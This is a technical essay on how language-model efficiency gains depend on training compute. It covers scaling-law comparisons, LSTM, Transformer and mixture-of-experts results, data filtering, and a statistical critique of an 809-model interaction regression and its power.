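In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Under their rule, parameters grow as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute. Under the 2022 Chinchilla law, the two grow at similar rates, with parameters growing as C^0.45 and tokens as C^0.55. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla law gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens.

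Gundlach and colleagues worked out the difference on paper. They assumed that the Chinchilla law is correct:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

They then inserted each rule for N and D and calculated how much compute the better rule saves. Under the Chinchilla rule, the two reducible terms shrink at the same rate, and the loss above the floor is a pure power law in compute. Its exponent is 0.34 × 0.28/(0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.154. Under the Kaplan rule, the parameter term shrinks as C^(−0.25) but the data term only as C^(−0.076), so their sum is a curve on logarithmic axes. Their formula gives these savings:

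| Training compute (FLOP) | Compute saved by the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6× |
| 10^17 | 1.5× |
| 10^19 | 1.0× |
| 10^20 | 1.2× |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7× |
| 10^24 | 18× |
| 10^26 | 130× |

The two rules agree near 10^19 FLOP. The Kaplan rule makes models too small below that point and trains increasingly large models on too little data above it. The gain from the new rule therefore depends strongly on scale, even though the law's exponents, 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, stay the same. At very high compute, the Kaplan curve straightens out, with a slope of 0.076. Someone who fitted lines only to large models, without knowing how their developers had sized them, could mistake the new rule for an innovation that doubles the exponent.

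The 1,309 includes the factor of 3.7 because the 2017 Transformer in the experiment already had plenty of data. That total consists of a factor of 352 for moving from the LSTM to a Transformer sized by the Kaplan rule and a factor of 3.7 for resizing that Transformer. An error in the calculation would change the credit given to each step but not the total.

### Progress relative to what?

If efficiency gains grow with compute, the measured pace of progress depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. Suppose a developer adopts a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer and never improves it, but trains it with more compute each year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year. Relative to dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, their efficiency advantage stays at a factor of 2, so the growth rate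 is zero.

The 63 percent comes entirely from scaling. The modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as about C^0.39, so if compute rises 3.5-fold a year, the gain grows by a factor of 3.5^0.39, or about 1.63, each year. An analyst who assumed the two architectures had parallel scaling lines would attribute this growth to a steady stream of new ideas, although it came from applying more compute to one old idea. The same models would seem to improve faster and faster past 10^19 FLOP if they were measured against a Transformer sized by the Kaplan rule.

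This makes historical rates harder to use in forecasts. A rate measured from an LSTM baseline may describe the past correctly, but it does not imply that next year's algorithm will beat this year's at the same compute. The single figure of 22,000 is also harder to interpret, because it combines improvements that any developer could use with advantages available only to developers with large budgets.

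### How far to trust the slopes

The experiment's models are tiny. Its largest runs used roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to, and a power law that holds over a couple of orders of magnitude may not hold over five more. A newsletter post from Epoch AI raises this objection to the first version and adds that the degree of scale dependence may change with scale. For example, the LSTM's disadvantage could level off or grow.

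Even if straight lines are right, small errors in their slopes can greatly change the total. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25 percent in either direction. When they held the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times, a spread of more than 70-fold. When they held the amplitudes fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million times. The narrower range is a better guide because the second test also changes the predicted losses inside the measured range, so the lines no longer fit the experiment.

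Scatter alone is unlikely to cause an error that large, because a quarter of the gap is about 0.006, several times the interval on the LSTM's exponent. The floor also matters less, since values between 1.6 and 2.2 changed the total relatively little. Even at the low end of the range, with a total of 485 and the scale-invariant factors still at 2.6, scale-dependent changes would still account for about 85 percent of the gain, measured in logarithms.

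The LSTM baseline is the weakest point. If the larger LSTMs were tuned less well than the smaller ones, the fitted exponent would be too low and the extrapolated gain too high. Gundlach and colleagues did check some alternatives. Dropout, a standard technique for LSTMs at the time, raised a test model's loss from 5.9 to 6.5. Two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer LSTMs at every scale and had an even lower exponent.

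Other choices could still have held the LSTM back. The team searched for learning rates on networks up to 256 units wide, but the LSTMs went up to 384, so it extrapolated the rates for the largest ones. Following an established recipe, it also trained the LSTM on 32 tokens at a time, whereas the Transformer learned from all 128 tokens of each sequence. That may have limited how well the LSTM learned to use distant context. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that thorough tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's scaling. They found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, while researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers. They also note that plain gradient descent long seemed much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a recent study nearly closed the gap with better settings.

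### Independent comparisons

A study of speech also suggests that some innovations raise the exponent. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained LSTMs and Transformers at Amazon on up to 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands. The models predicted the next few moments of sound from what came before. Both architectures approached the same minimum loss, but the exponent for compute was 0.197 for Transformers and 0.167 for LSTMs. Halving the loss above that minimum took about 34 times the compute for a Transformer and 64 times for an LSTM. The LSTMs did better at small sizes, but the Transformers overtook them at larger ones.

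In the speech study, the Transformer's gain grows only as about C^0.18, roughly half the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues found for text. The study used a different measure of error and reported no intervals for its exponents, so its results don't establish the size of the effect. They do add evidence from a different team, dataset and implementation that the difference has the same sign.

This is consistent with the experiments in which very different networks had the same exponent. Neither Hestness and colleagues nor Bansal and colleagues compared a purely recurrent language model with a pure Transformer. Both also measured data exponents, which only partly determine the compute exponent. In a Chinchilla-type scaling law, the compute exponent is αβ/(α + β), where α is the parameter exponent and β is the data exponent. An architecture that makes better use of additional parameters raises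 α, and therefore the compute exponent, even if β stays the same.

The evidence from individual improvements to the Transformer is much weaker. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divided innovations into "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly at large scale, and "compute-independent" ones. It used the training compute of translation systems published in 2017 to estimate that the Transformer itself was equivalent to a 20- to 50-fold increase in compute. This is reasonably close to the 77-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate for the same period, given that the tasks and the rival systems differ. But the 20- to 50-fold estimate compares systems at only one scale, so it cannot show how the gain changes with scale.

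Sanderson and colleagues also measured the compute-equivalent gain of several changes in models of about 50 and 110 million parameters.

| Change | Their category | Gain at 50M parameters | Gain at 110M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
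| Both of the above plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

They read the rise in the top two rows as a sign that these changes begin to help as scale increases. Yet the gains that were supposedly independent of scale fell sharply, and every figure moved towards 1. A single measurement effect would explain all of this more simply. For instance, both model sizes trained for the same 50,000 steps, so the larger model was further from convergence. Its loss was still falling quickly, so a given difference in loss corresponded to fewer steps.

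The gains reported in the top two rows also conflict with the study's own definition. In the larger model, both kinds of attention ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which should give a gain of at least 1, but the reported values are below 1. Josephson (2025), a member of the team, acknowledges in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the classification relies on earlier literature because the team did not test the changes across many scales. The results support the idea that a small experiment can misjudge an innovation, but they provide little evidence about exponents.

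### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models are a more important case, because developers adopted them after the Transformer and use them in very large systems. Such a model replaces some of a Transformer's layers with many smaller networks, called experts. A routing component selects a few experts to process each token, so the model can have many more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token.

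An early study, *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022), reported that the improvement from adding experts follows a power law in their number but shrinks as the underlying model grows, although it would remain positive beyond 900 billion parameters. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024), Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues attributed this decline to how the earlier models were trained and built. All of them were trained on 130 billion tokens regardless of size, so the larger ones had too little data, and their experts were always as large as the layer they replaced.

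Krajewski and colleagues varied training length and expert size in more than 100 runs, with models of up to 3.7 billion parameters. They concluded that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and they extrapolated that this factor exceeds 40 beyond 10^25 FLOP.

The fitted exponents show that a change in slope explains little of this widening. They are 0.126 for parameters and 0.127 for data in dense models, and 0.115 and 0.147 in mixture-of-experts models. With the formula above, the compute exponents are about 0.063 for dense models and 0.065 for mixture-of-experts models. This 2 percent difference would increase the gain by only about a quarter between 10^20 and 10^25 FLOP. The rest of the widening presumably comes from choosing a new expert size at each budget. Both fits also share a floor of 0.47, far below the 1.7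 to 2.0 that other studies of web text have found, and an error in the floor can easily distort exponents this close together.

A larger study also finds a gain that grows with scale, but estimates a much smaller one. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at Ant Group and measured how many times more compute a dense model needs to reach the same loss as a mixture-of-experts model. Between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP, this gain rose with compute for every design they tested, and it rose faster for designs that use a smaller share of their experts on each token. For a model that uses about 3 percent of its experts, their fitted equation predicts that the gain grows roughly as C^0.1, or by about a quarter for each tenfold increase in compute, and is more than 7 at 10^22 FLOP.

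To check the prediction, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute. This is good evidence for the size of the gain at that scale, which is well above the scale of the runs used for the fit, but a single pair of models does not test the slope. In theory, the exponent may or may not change. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) identifies conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law and not its exponents.

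Forethought uses these results to argue that Gundlach and colleagues understate scale dependence by giving mixture-of-experts a constant factor of 2. If the factor were 7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their total gain would rise from 3,360 to about 12,000, and about 97 percent of its logarithm would be scale-dependent. If compute grows 3.5-fold a year, a mixture-of-experts gain over dense Transformers that rises as C^0.1 would give apparent progress of about 13 percent a year, whereas a constant gain would give none.

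Gundlach and colleagues have a partial answer. Several studies they cite found gains of 2 or less with a fixed number of experts, and the better methods for increasing that number mostly came after 2023, when their accounting ends. The estimates of 2, 7 and 20 also disagree too much to show how fast the gain grows. Researchers first need to agree on how large it is at one scale, compared with equally well-tuned dense models.

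### Better data can work in the opposite direction

The LSTM experiment held the dataset fixed, but much of the progress may have come from data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined seven published model recipes, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, with seven public datasets from the same years. They trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, switching from the oldest dataset to the newest was equivalent to multiplying compute by 12.0, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was equivalent to multiplying it by 3.7.

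Patel and Han found little sign that a new recipe needs new data to work. In a grid of all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, fixed effects for the recipe and the dataset, added together, explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. But the grid covers only one level of compute, so it does not show whether either effect grows with scale. Patel and Han expect some of the value of newer recipes to appear only in larger models, where the recipes may help mainly by keeping training stable. They suspect that better data may matter less in larger models, because junk data takes up some of a small model's limited capacity, while a large model has enough to learn the rest as well.

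Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested this idea in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They drew a random pool of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it. The mildest filter kept about half of the text and the strictest about 2 percent. They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text many times in the longer runs.

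The unfiltered pool gave the worst results with little compute, but with enough compute, models of 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on it than on any of the five filtered versions. A filtered dataset contains less to learn, and repeating it brings diminishing returns. Large models could even use text that looks worthless. When Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words in random order, a 330-million-parameter model trained for long enough usually ended up better than without them, perhaps because it could still learn which words occur together.

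The compute-equivalent gain from filtering therefore shrinks as compute grows and eventually falls below 1. In the translation experiments of Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, a better filter acted as a constant multiplier on the amount of data. One difference is that Mohri and colleagues were looking for the best result a fixed pool of data could give, however much compute that took, so their models had to reuse scarce text.

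The reversal is far off for real systems. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with pools of up to 10 billion tokens and one standard filter, then extrapolated to a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens. They predict that the unfiltered collection could become the better choice at about 10^30 FLOP. This is also a long extrapolation, and it covers only filtering. New sources of text or synthetic data might scale differently. Gundlach and colleagues cite work in which careful data pruning made loss fall faster than any power law.

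It is harder to tell whether post-training, the further training that follows the initial learning from text, raises the exponent. Forethought thinks it likely that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers becomes more valuable with scale. The method strengthens a model's successful attempts, so it helps little when a small model almost never succeeds, and several studies have found that small models stop improving at a much lower level. But as Forethought points out, nobody has published a function relating this gain to training compute, like the one Gundlach and colleagues published for the Transformer.

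## How an interaction test looks for a shift, and what the 809-model test found

The controlled experiments use tiny models, and few researchers could afford to retrain old and new methods at the scale of current systems. They can instead study released models, hundreds of which have a public benchmark score, a release date and enough published detail to estimate their training compute. If performance responds more strongly to compute under newer methods, the line relating log-odds to log compute should be steeper for recent models than for older ones. An interaction test is a regression that estimates this difference in slope.

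### From one slope to several

The starting point is a pooled regression, which fits parallel lines to all the models at once. Mertens and colleagues use this form:

Y_i = β0 + β·log10(C_i) + δ_t + ν_j + ε_i

Y_i is the log-odds of model i's score, and C_i is its training compute. Models released in period t share the effect δ_t, and models from developer j share the effect ν_j. ε_i is the residual. One period and one group of developers serve as baselines, with effects of zero, so every other period or developer effect is a difference from its baseline.

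The slope β is how much higher the log-odds are with ten times the compute, among models from the same period and developer. The period effect is how far a period's line is above the baseline. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows this kind of improvement as a shift to the left rather than upward, which is equivalent when the lines are straight and parallel.

Lines with different slopes have no single leftward shift. To allow for them, one adds the product of log compute and an indicator that equals 1 for models from a given period and 0 for all others:

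Y_i = β0 + β·log10(C_i) + δ_t + β_shift,t·log10(C_i) + ν_j + ε_i

This product is the interaction term, and its coefficient, β_shift, is the difference between that period's slope and the baseline slope. β_shift should be zero if better algorithms act as a constant multiplier, and positive if they raise the compute slope.

The new term changes what the other coefficients mean. β is now the slope in the baseline period alone, and the period effect is the gap between the two lines where log10(C) is zero, which means a training run of one FLOP. Suppose the newer line is 0.7 higher at 10^23 FLOP and its slope is greater by 0.16. The gap falls by 0.16 for each of the 23 orders of magnitude down to one FLOP, so the period effect is 0.7 − 3.68, or about −3. A regression table would then show a large negative period effect for a period in which models improved. Its standard error would be large too,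 because any error in the slope is multiplied by 23.

Subtracting a typical value, such as 23, from log10(C) before running the regression removes the problem, because the period effect is then the gap at 10^23 FLOP. This is called centring, and it doesn't change the slopes, their standard errors or the model's predictions.

In this notation, the compute-equivalent gain for two lines with different slopes is

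M(C) = 10^((δ + β_shift·log10(C))/β)

The multiplier is therefore proportional to C^(β_shift/β). When the data are centred, log10(C) means the logarithm of compute relative to the reference point. In the example above, with a baseline slope of 0.64, the multiplier is about 4 at 10^21 FLOP, 12 at 10^23 and 39 at 10^25.

### What the data must contain

Each period has an unknown level and an unknown slope, so estimating both requires models of many sizes from that period. A single recent frontier model fits a steeper line and a higher line parallel to the old one equally well. Telling these apart requires a smaller model trained with the same new methods.

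Adding more dates doesn't help if the data include only the largest model from each date. If log compute rises steadily with time, as c0 + g·t, then the product of time and log compute is c0·t + g·t². A rising slope would then look exactly like a constant slope with accelerating progress, or like a curved relation between log-odds and compute.

Real datasets are less extreme, but the same problem limits their precision. In the simplest case, the standard error of a slope is about σ/(s·√n), where σ is the scatter of the models around the line, s is the standard deviation of their log compute and n is the number of models. Halving s therefore doubles the standard error, as would discarding three quarters of the models. Uncertainty in the baseline slope also adds to the uncertainty of every comparison with a later period.

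Ho and colleagues had this difficulty in their 2025 benchmark study even without an interaction term. To check their main method, they regressed capability on log compute and release date, estimating the slope from the data. The estimated efficiency gain was about 20 times a year, with a 95 percent interval from 7 to 40, compared with about 6 in their main analysis. They cautioned that compute had grown as algorithms improved, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed. When compute and time are this hard to separate, an interaction term, which is the product of the two, is even harder to estimate.

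*Revisiting algorithmic progress* is a post about a similar study of image classifiers. In the comments, one of the researchers wrote that models trained with unusual amounts of compute for their year would help substantially. Such models are scarce, partly because techniques for large models often do worse than older ones when scaled down, so developers have little reason to use them on small budgets. This weaker performance at small scale is itself a form of scale dependence, and it keeps some of the small models that would best reveal that dependence out of the data.

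Even with a good spread of model sizes, the estimated slope can be wrong if the larger models also have better methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose their compute after seeing how good their algorithms are, for example in small experiments. A regression can recover the true slope, β, only if compute is unrelated to unrecorded algorithmic quality among models from the same time. Otherwise the estimated slope is β·(1 + κ), where κ measures how fast the log of unrecorded quality rises with the log of compute.

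An interaction test can show a false shift if κ changes between periods. A constant κ multiplies the slope in every period by the same factor, so equal slopes remain equal. But if κ rose from 0 to 0.25 between two periods, the estimated slope would rise by 25 percent even if the true slope stayed the same. Developer effects remove lasting quality differences between developers, but not differences among one developer's own models.

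### The dataset and the main regression

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson published the most direct test of this kind in February 2026, using 809 models dating from October 2022 to March 2025. Most come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which the company Hugging Face tested openly downloadable models under uniform conditions. They added 87 models from the leaderboard of TIGER Lab, which created MMLU-Pro, to cover proprietary systems and some of the largest open ones. All scores are from MMLU-Pro and are corrected for blind guessing.

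Neither leaderboard reports how much text a model was trained on, so the team collected token counts by hand from release papers and developers' pages. For 16 models, including large proprietary ones, they used parameter and token estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. They left out ten reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering.

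Many of the remaining models are fine-tuned versions of others. The team found token counts for 211 base models, which underlie 770 entries on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and gave each version without its own count the count of its base model. The sample therefore contains far fewer separate large training runs than models. Compute still varies widely, with a model at the 95th percentile using 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th.

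Mertens and colleagues divided the models into three periods of almost equal size: October 2022 to September 2023, October 2023 to June 2024, and July 2024 to March 2025. They estimated a separate effect for each of ten major developers and sorted the other developers into three groups by the average compute of their models. The standard errors, in brackets in the table below, allow for correlated errors among models from the same developer.

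| Sample | Models | Compute slope | Period effect, Oct 2023–June 2024 | Period effect, July 2024–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.789 (0.192) | 0.702 (0.182) | 0.692 (0.128) |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 (0.142) | 0.152 (0.203) | 0.307 (0.230) |
| Major developers, smaller half of models | 61 | 1.096 (0.240) | −0.240 (0.317) | 0.257 (0.468) |
| Major developers, larger half of models | 61 | 0.467 (0.116) | 0.748 (0.148) | 0.799 (0.271) |

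In the full sample, shared progress from the first period to the last was equivalent to using 7.5 times as much compute. The same conversion gives about 7.8 times for progress from the first period to the second, so the third shows no further gain. If shared algorithms hardly improved after mid-2024, comparing the slopes of the last two periods provides little evidence about how improvement affects the slope.

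The timing may depend on which developers are in the sample. Among the major developers, the multiplier is about 1.5 in the second period and 2.2 in the third, and neither period effect differs significantly from zero. The estimate of shared progress also excludes each developer's lasting advantage, which goes into a separate effect for that developer. Among the major developers, this effect ranges from 2.3 times the compute efficiency of small developers for DeepSeek to about 61 times for Microsoft and Nvidia. Improvements that one developer makes over time and keeps to itself go partly into the residual. Among models from the major developers, those at the 90th percentile of the residuals are 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th. In the full sample, 47 percent of the variation remains unexplained.

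The last two rows of the table give an informal view of scale dependence that Mertens and colleagues do not discuss. If the newer line is steeper, the period effect should be greater among large models than among small ones. This holds in the second period, when the effect is 0.748 for the larger half and −0.240 for the smaller half. This gap of about 1.0 is large relative to the two standard errors. But each half has only 61 models from at most ten developers, and standard errors of this type are often too small with so few groups. The two regressions also estimate their developer effects separately. By the third period the gap narrows to about 0.5, with much wider uncertainty.

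In those rows, the slope of log-odds against compute is much steeper among the smaller models than among the larger ones. A single straight line may therefore describe the whole range poorly, which matters for any test that compares periods with different mixes of model sizes.

### The estimated shifts

Mertens and colleagues tested for a changing slope by adding the interaction terms to their main regression, keeping all 809 models. The table below gives their estimates, with standard errors in brackets. The total slopes and the last column follow from those estimates.

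| Release period | Shift from the first period's slope | Compute slope | Growth in the gain for each tenfold rise in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2022–Sept 2023 | baseline | 0.642 (0.252) | – |
| Oct 2023–June 2024 | +0.128 (0.169) | 0.770 | 1.6× |
| July 2024–March 2025 | +0.160 (0.193) | 0.802 | 1.8× |

Mertens and colleagues reasoned that if shared progress changed the exponent on compute, the shifts should be positive and statistically significant. Both shifts are positive, but each is smaller than its standard error, so neither is significant. They conclude that they have no evidence of a statistically meaningful change in the compute elasticity over time. They present this result as a robustness check on their main regression.

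The estimates are fairly large. A shift of 0.160 makes the slope 25 percent steeper, as in the invented example with slopes of 0.8 and 1.0, so the gain would again grow roughly as the fourth root of compute. The gain would increase about sixfold between the 5th and 95th percentiles of compute in this sample. The published table omits the period effects for this regression, so readers can calculate how fast M(C) grows but not its value at any particular scale.

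Such a shift would also complicate the paper's main finding, that compute explains most progress at the frontier. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, log-odds rose by 2.5. Assuming a constant slope, Mertens and colleagues attribute +2.9 to compute, +0.7 to shared progress, +0.3 to the difference between the developers, and −1.3 to GPT-4.5's relatively poor use of its compute. But the same increase in compute, 3.7 orders of magnitude, would raise log-odds by about 2.4 at the first period's slope and 3.0 at the last period's. The difference of 0.6 would come from better algorithms and more compute acting together, so it could not be attributed to either alone.

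Both shifts have the sign that a rising slope predicts, but they are not independent evidence, because each is measured from the same first-period slope. If that slope was estimated too low by chance, both shifts would be too high. A joint test of whether both shifts are zero would account for this, but Mertens and colleagues don't report one. Such a test requires the covariance between the estimates as well as their standard errors. Adding the interaction terms barely improves the fit, raising R² from 0.526 to 0.53.

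Mertens and colleagues also report the interaction only for MMLU-Pro. They repeat their main analysis on MATH Level 5, which contains hard competition problems, and find that shared progress was equivalent to using 11 times the compute. A changing slope might be easier to find there because methods improved more, but models also vary much more in compute efficiency, with the 90th percentile 186 times the 10th. How much the MMLU-Pro estimates can rule out depends on their confidence intervals and the power of the test.

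### Other designs

Dividing the models into periods lets the slope move in any pattern from one period to the next, but it treats all models within a period alike. One could instead multiply log compute by the release date itself:

Y = β0 + β·log10(C) + γ·t + θ·t·log10(C) + ν + ε

Here θ is the change in slope per unit of time. A single coefficient uses all the data and makes a steady rise in the slope easier to detect. It summarizes the change poorly if the slope jumps when developers adopt one important innovation, or if progress stalls halfway through, as the period effects in the full sample suggest. Ho and colleagues used this kind of design in 2024 when they fitted time-varying exponents.

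In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) combine a smooth time trend with a separate slope for later models. They use largely the same leaderboard data, plus about 2,400 models they tested themselves. Their regression estimates the score that only 2 percent of comparable models exceed, with size measured by parameter count. The coefficient on the logarithm of size rises from 0.00 for earlier models to 0.47 for later ones on MMLU-Pro, and from 0.25 to 0.76 on MATH Level 5.

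These changes are much larger than those Mertens and colleagues found, but Zhang and colleagues report no standard errors for them. An initial slope of zero is also hard to believe, because it would mean model size made no difference to the best early scores on MMLU-Pro. Parameter count is only one part of compute. If developers change how much text they train models of different sizes on, the slope for parameters can change while the slope for compute stays the same.

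In a separate analysis of training compute, Zhang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores from one period and checked how well it described the next. They intended 98 percent of models to fall below the curve, and on MMLU-Pro and three other benchmarks, the share of new models below it stayed within 2 percentage points of that target. The first period ends in June 2024, so this stability covers the time when Mertens and colleagues also found no further shared progress. On MATH Level 5, the curve kept rising, mainly among models with the most compute. A steeper line would produce this pattern, although a parallel shift in log-odds can look similar on a plot of raw scores. For example, a shift of 1 in log-odds lifts a model at 50 percent to 73 percent but one at 1 percent only to about 3 percent.

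Another option is to fit each period separately and apply a Chow test, which checks whether separate regressions fit significantly better than a pooled one:

F = [(S_pooled − S_separate)/q] / [S_separate/(n − k)]

S is the sum of squared residuals, q is the number of extra coefficients in the separate regressions, k is their total number of coefficients and n is the number of models. A large F is evidence against pooling. The basic test also responds to changes in level and in the developer effects, so it does not isolate the slope. If only the slopes are allowed to differ, it becomes the joint test of the interaction terms. The basic formula assumes independent errors, which is doubtful when hundreds of models share a few base models.

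Researchers can also fit each model family separately. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) notes that each family has its own slope and intercept on each benchmark. Separate fits avoid mixing different methods, but a family often has only three to five models, too few to estimate a slope precisely.

Researchers can also choose between equations by how well they predict data left out of the fit, as Ho and colleagues did in 2024. This guards against adding terms that only fit noise. It is less suitable for deciding whether two slopes are equal, because a small difference in slope barely affects predictions in the middle of the data, where most models are. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) gives an example outside language modelling. For five of six types of model, one exponent shared across datasets explained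 almost as much variation as separate exponents, with R² lower by at most 0.011. Yet for most types, fewer than half the points lay within a factor of about three of the shared line. By the same reasoning, the tiny rise in R² in the 809-model test is not good evidence that the slopes are equal.

Partial pooling is a compromise between one common slope and separate ones. It treats the periods' slopes as draws from a shared distribution and pulls each estimate towards the average, with noisier estimates pulled more strongly. If true shifts are typically about 0.1 in size, an estimate with a standard error of 0.193 keeps 0.1²/(0.1² + 0.193²), or 21 percent, of its value. The shift of 0.160 would then shrink to 0.034. But three periods are too few to estimate the typical size of true shifts well, so the result depends heavily on what the researcher assumes. *Sloth* (2024) pools more strongly,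 across families of models. It assumes that compute affects the underlying skills of all families in a similar way and that families differ mainly in efficiency, which it can then estimate from a single model per family. This helps with prediction, but it assumes the equal slopes that an interaction test is meant to check.

Controlled retraining avoids most of these difficulties because the experimenter chooses the compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained old and new recipes at the same sizes on the same data, so hidden differences between developers did not affect the comparison. The design can also give a precise answer when nothing changes. When they compared the optimisers Adam and plain gradient descent across scales, they found an apparently constant gain. However, the method tests only a few chosen recipes in small models, whereas the 809-model regression covers whatever developers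 did, up to the scale of GPT-4.5.

Whitfill recommends such experiments or, if those aren't possible, an instrument, meaning an outside event that changes how much compute developers use without affecting the quality of their algorithms. An unexpected delay in chip deliveries might qualify if it hit only some developers. Researchers would need such an event in more than one period to test for a changing slope.

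## What the null result rules out and what it leaves open

In the 809-model regression, the compute slope rose by an estimated 0.160 between the first and last release periods, with a standard error of 0.193. The standard error is how much such an estimate would typically vary between samples of models. Chance alone could easily produce an estimated rise of 0.160 if the true slope had not changed, but the true rise could also be much larger than 0.160.

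A 95 percent confidence interval contains every value of the true shift that a test at the usual 5 percent level would not reject. It extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The table below gives the intervals for both shifts that Mertens and colleagues report, in log-odds per tenfold rise in compute and as a percentage of the first-period slope of 0.642.

| Release period | Estimated shift | 95% interval | Change in slope | 95% interval for the change |
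|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023–June 2024 | +0.128 | −0.20 to +0.46 | +20% | −32% to +72% |
| July 2024–March 2025 | +0.160 | −0.22 to +0.54 | +25% | −34% to +84% |

By the last period, then, the slope could have fallen by a third or risen by more than 80 percent. These percentages look more precise than they are because they treat the first-period slope as known exactly, when its own interval runs from about 0.15 to 1.14. A shift of 0.160 would raise a slope at the top of that range by only 14 percent, but it would more than double one at the bottom.

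The shift has a smaller standard error than the first-period slope (0.193 against 0.252), even though it is a difference between two uncertain slopes. This can happen only if the errors in the two slopes tend to go in the same direction and partly cancel, perhaps because many developers released models in both periods.

### The same interval in units of compute

If the point estimate is right, the efficiency gain from newer methods grows with compute C as about C^0.25. The gain would grow about eightfold over the 5,000-fold increase in compute from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the best models of the first and last periods.

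This is slightly more than the 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues attribute to all shared progress, so the term they found statistically insignificant could matter as much as shared progress at the frontier.

The interval is far wider than this comparison suggests. Over the same range of compute, the gain from newer methods would shrink 18-fold at the interval's lower end and grow about 1,300-fold at its upper end. The regression therefore provides very little information about whether the newest algorithms are worth much more to the largest developers than to small ones.

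### How large a shift the test could have found

The minimum detectable effect is conventionally the smallest true shift that would produce a significant result 80 percent of the time. An estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates follow a bell curve around the true shift, and 80 percent of them fall above the point 0.84 standard errors below it. The true shift therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.8, standard errors from zero. The standard error for the last period is 0.193, so the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 0.193, or 0.54, which would make the slope 84 percent steeper.

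We can also ask how likely the test is to detect a shift of a given size, which is its power for that size. Gelman (2018), in *Don't calculate post-hoc power using observed estimate of effect size*, warns against using the study's own estimate as that size, because the estimate is noisy and makes the calculated power noisy too. Power calculated this way is just the p-value in another form. *Why ex-post power using estimated effect sizes is bad*, a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, illustrates the problem with simulated experiments that had a true power of about 80 percent. Those with insignificant results appeared, on average, to have a power of only 30 percent.

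It is better to take the size of the shift from outside the study. The controlled experiments on LSTMs and Transformers provide some candidates. For each one, the table below gives the power of the last-period test and how much the efficiency gain would grow over a 5,000-fold increase in compute.

| True rise in slope | Where the size comes from | Chance of a significant result | Growth in the gain over 5,000× compute |
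|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2017 Transformer to modern Transformer, text | 5% | 1.4× |
| 18% | LSTM to Transformer, speech | 9% | 4.6× |
| 39% | LSTM to modern Transformer, text | 25% | 28× |
| 84% | Minimum detectable effect | 80% | 1,300× |
| 100% | A doubling | 91% | 5,000× |

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of a decade's progress to the change of architecture in the third row. If the compute slope had risen by the same proportion as in that row between 2023 and 2025, this test would have detected the rise about one time in four.

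The first row may be more realistic, because developers had already moved to Transformers before the sample began. If the true rise is that small, the chance of a significant result is barely above the 5 percent expected when nothing has changed.

These comparisons assume that exponents for loss and slopes for benchmark scores change in proportion, which they need not do. Suppose the log-odds of a correct answer rise by κ for each tenfold fall in the loss above its floor. That excess loss falls as C^(−α), so the compute slope is

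b = κ·α

If κ stays the same, a 39 percent rise in α raises b by 39 percent. But κ describes how improvements in predicting text turn into correct answers on one test, and a new training method could change it. A 28 percent fall in κ would cancel a 39 percent rise in α. Training data that resemble exam questions might change κ without changing α. The percentages in the table are therefore useful for judging scale, but not for predicting what should have happened to MMLU-Pro scores.

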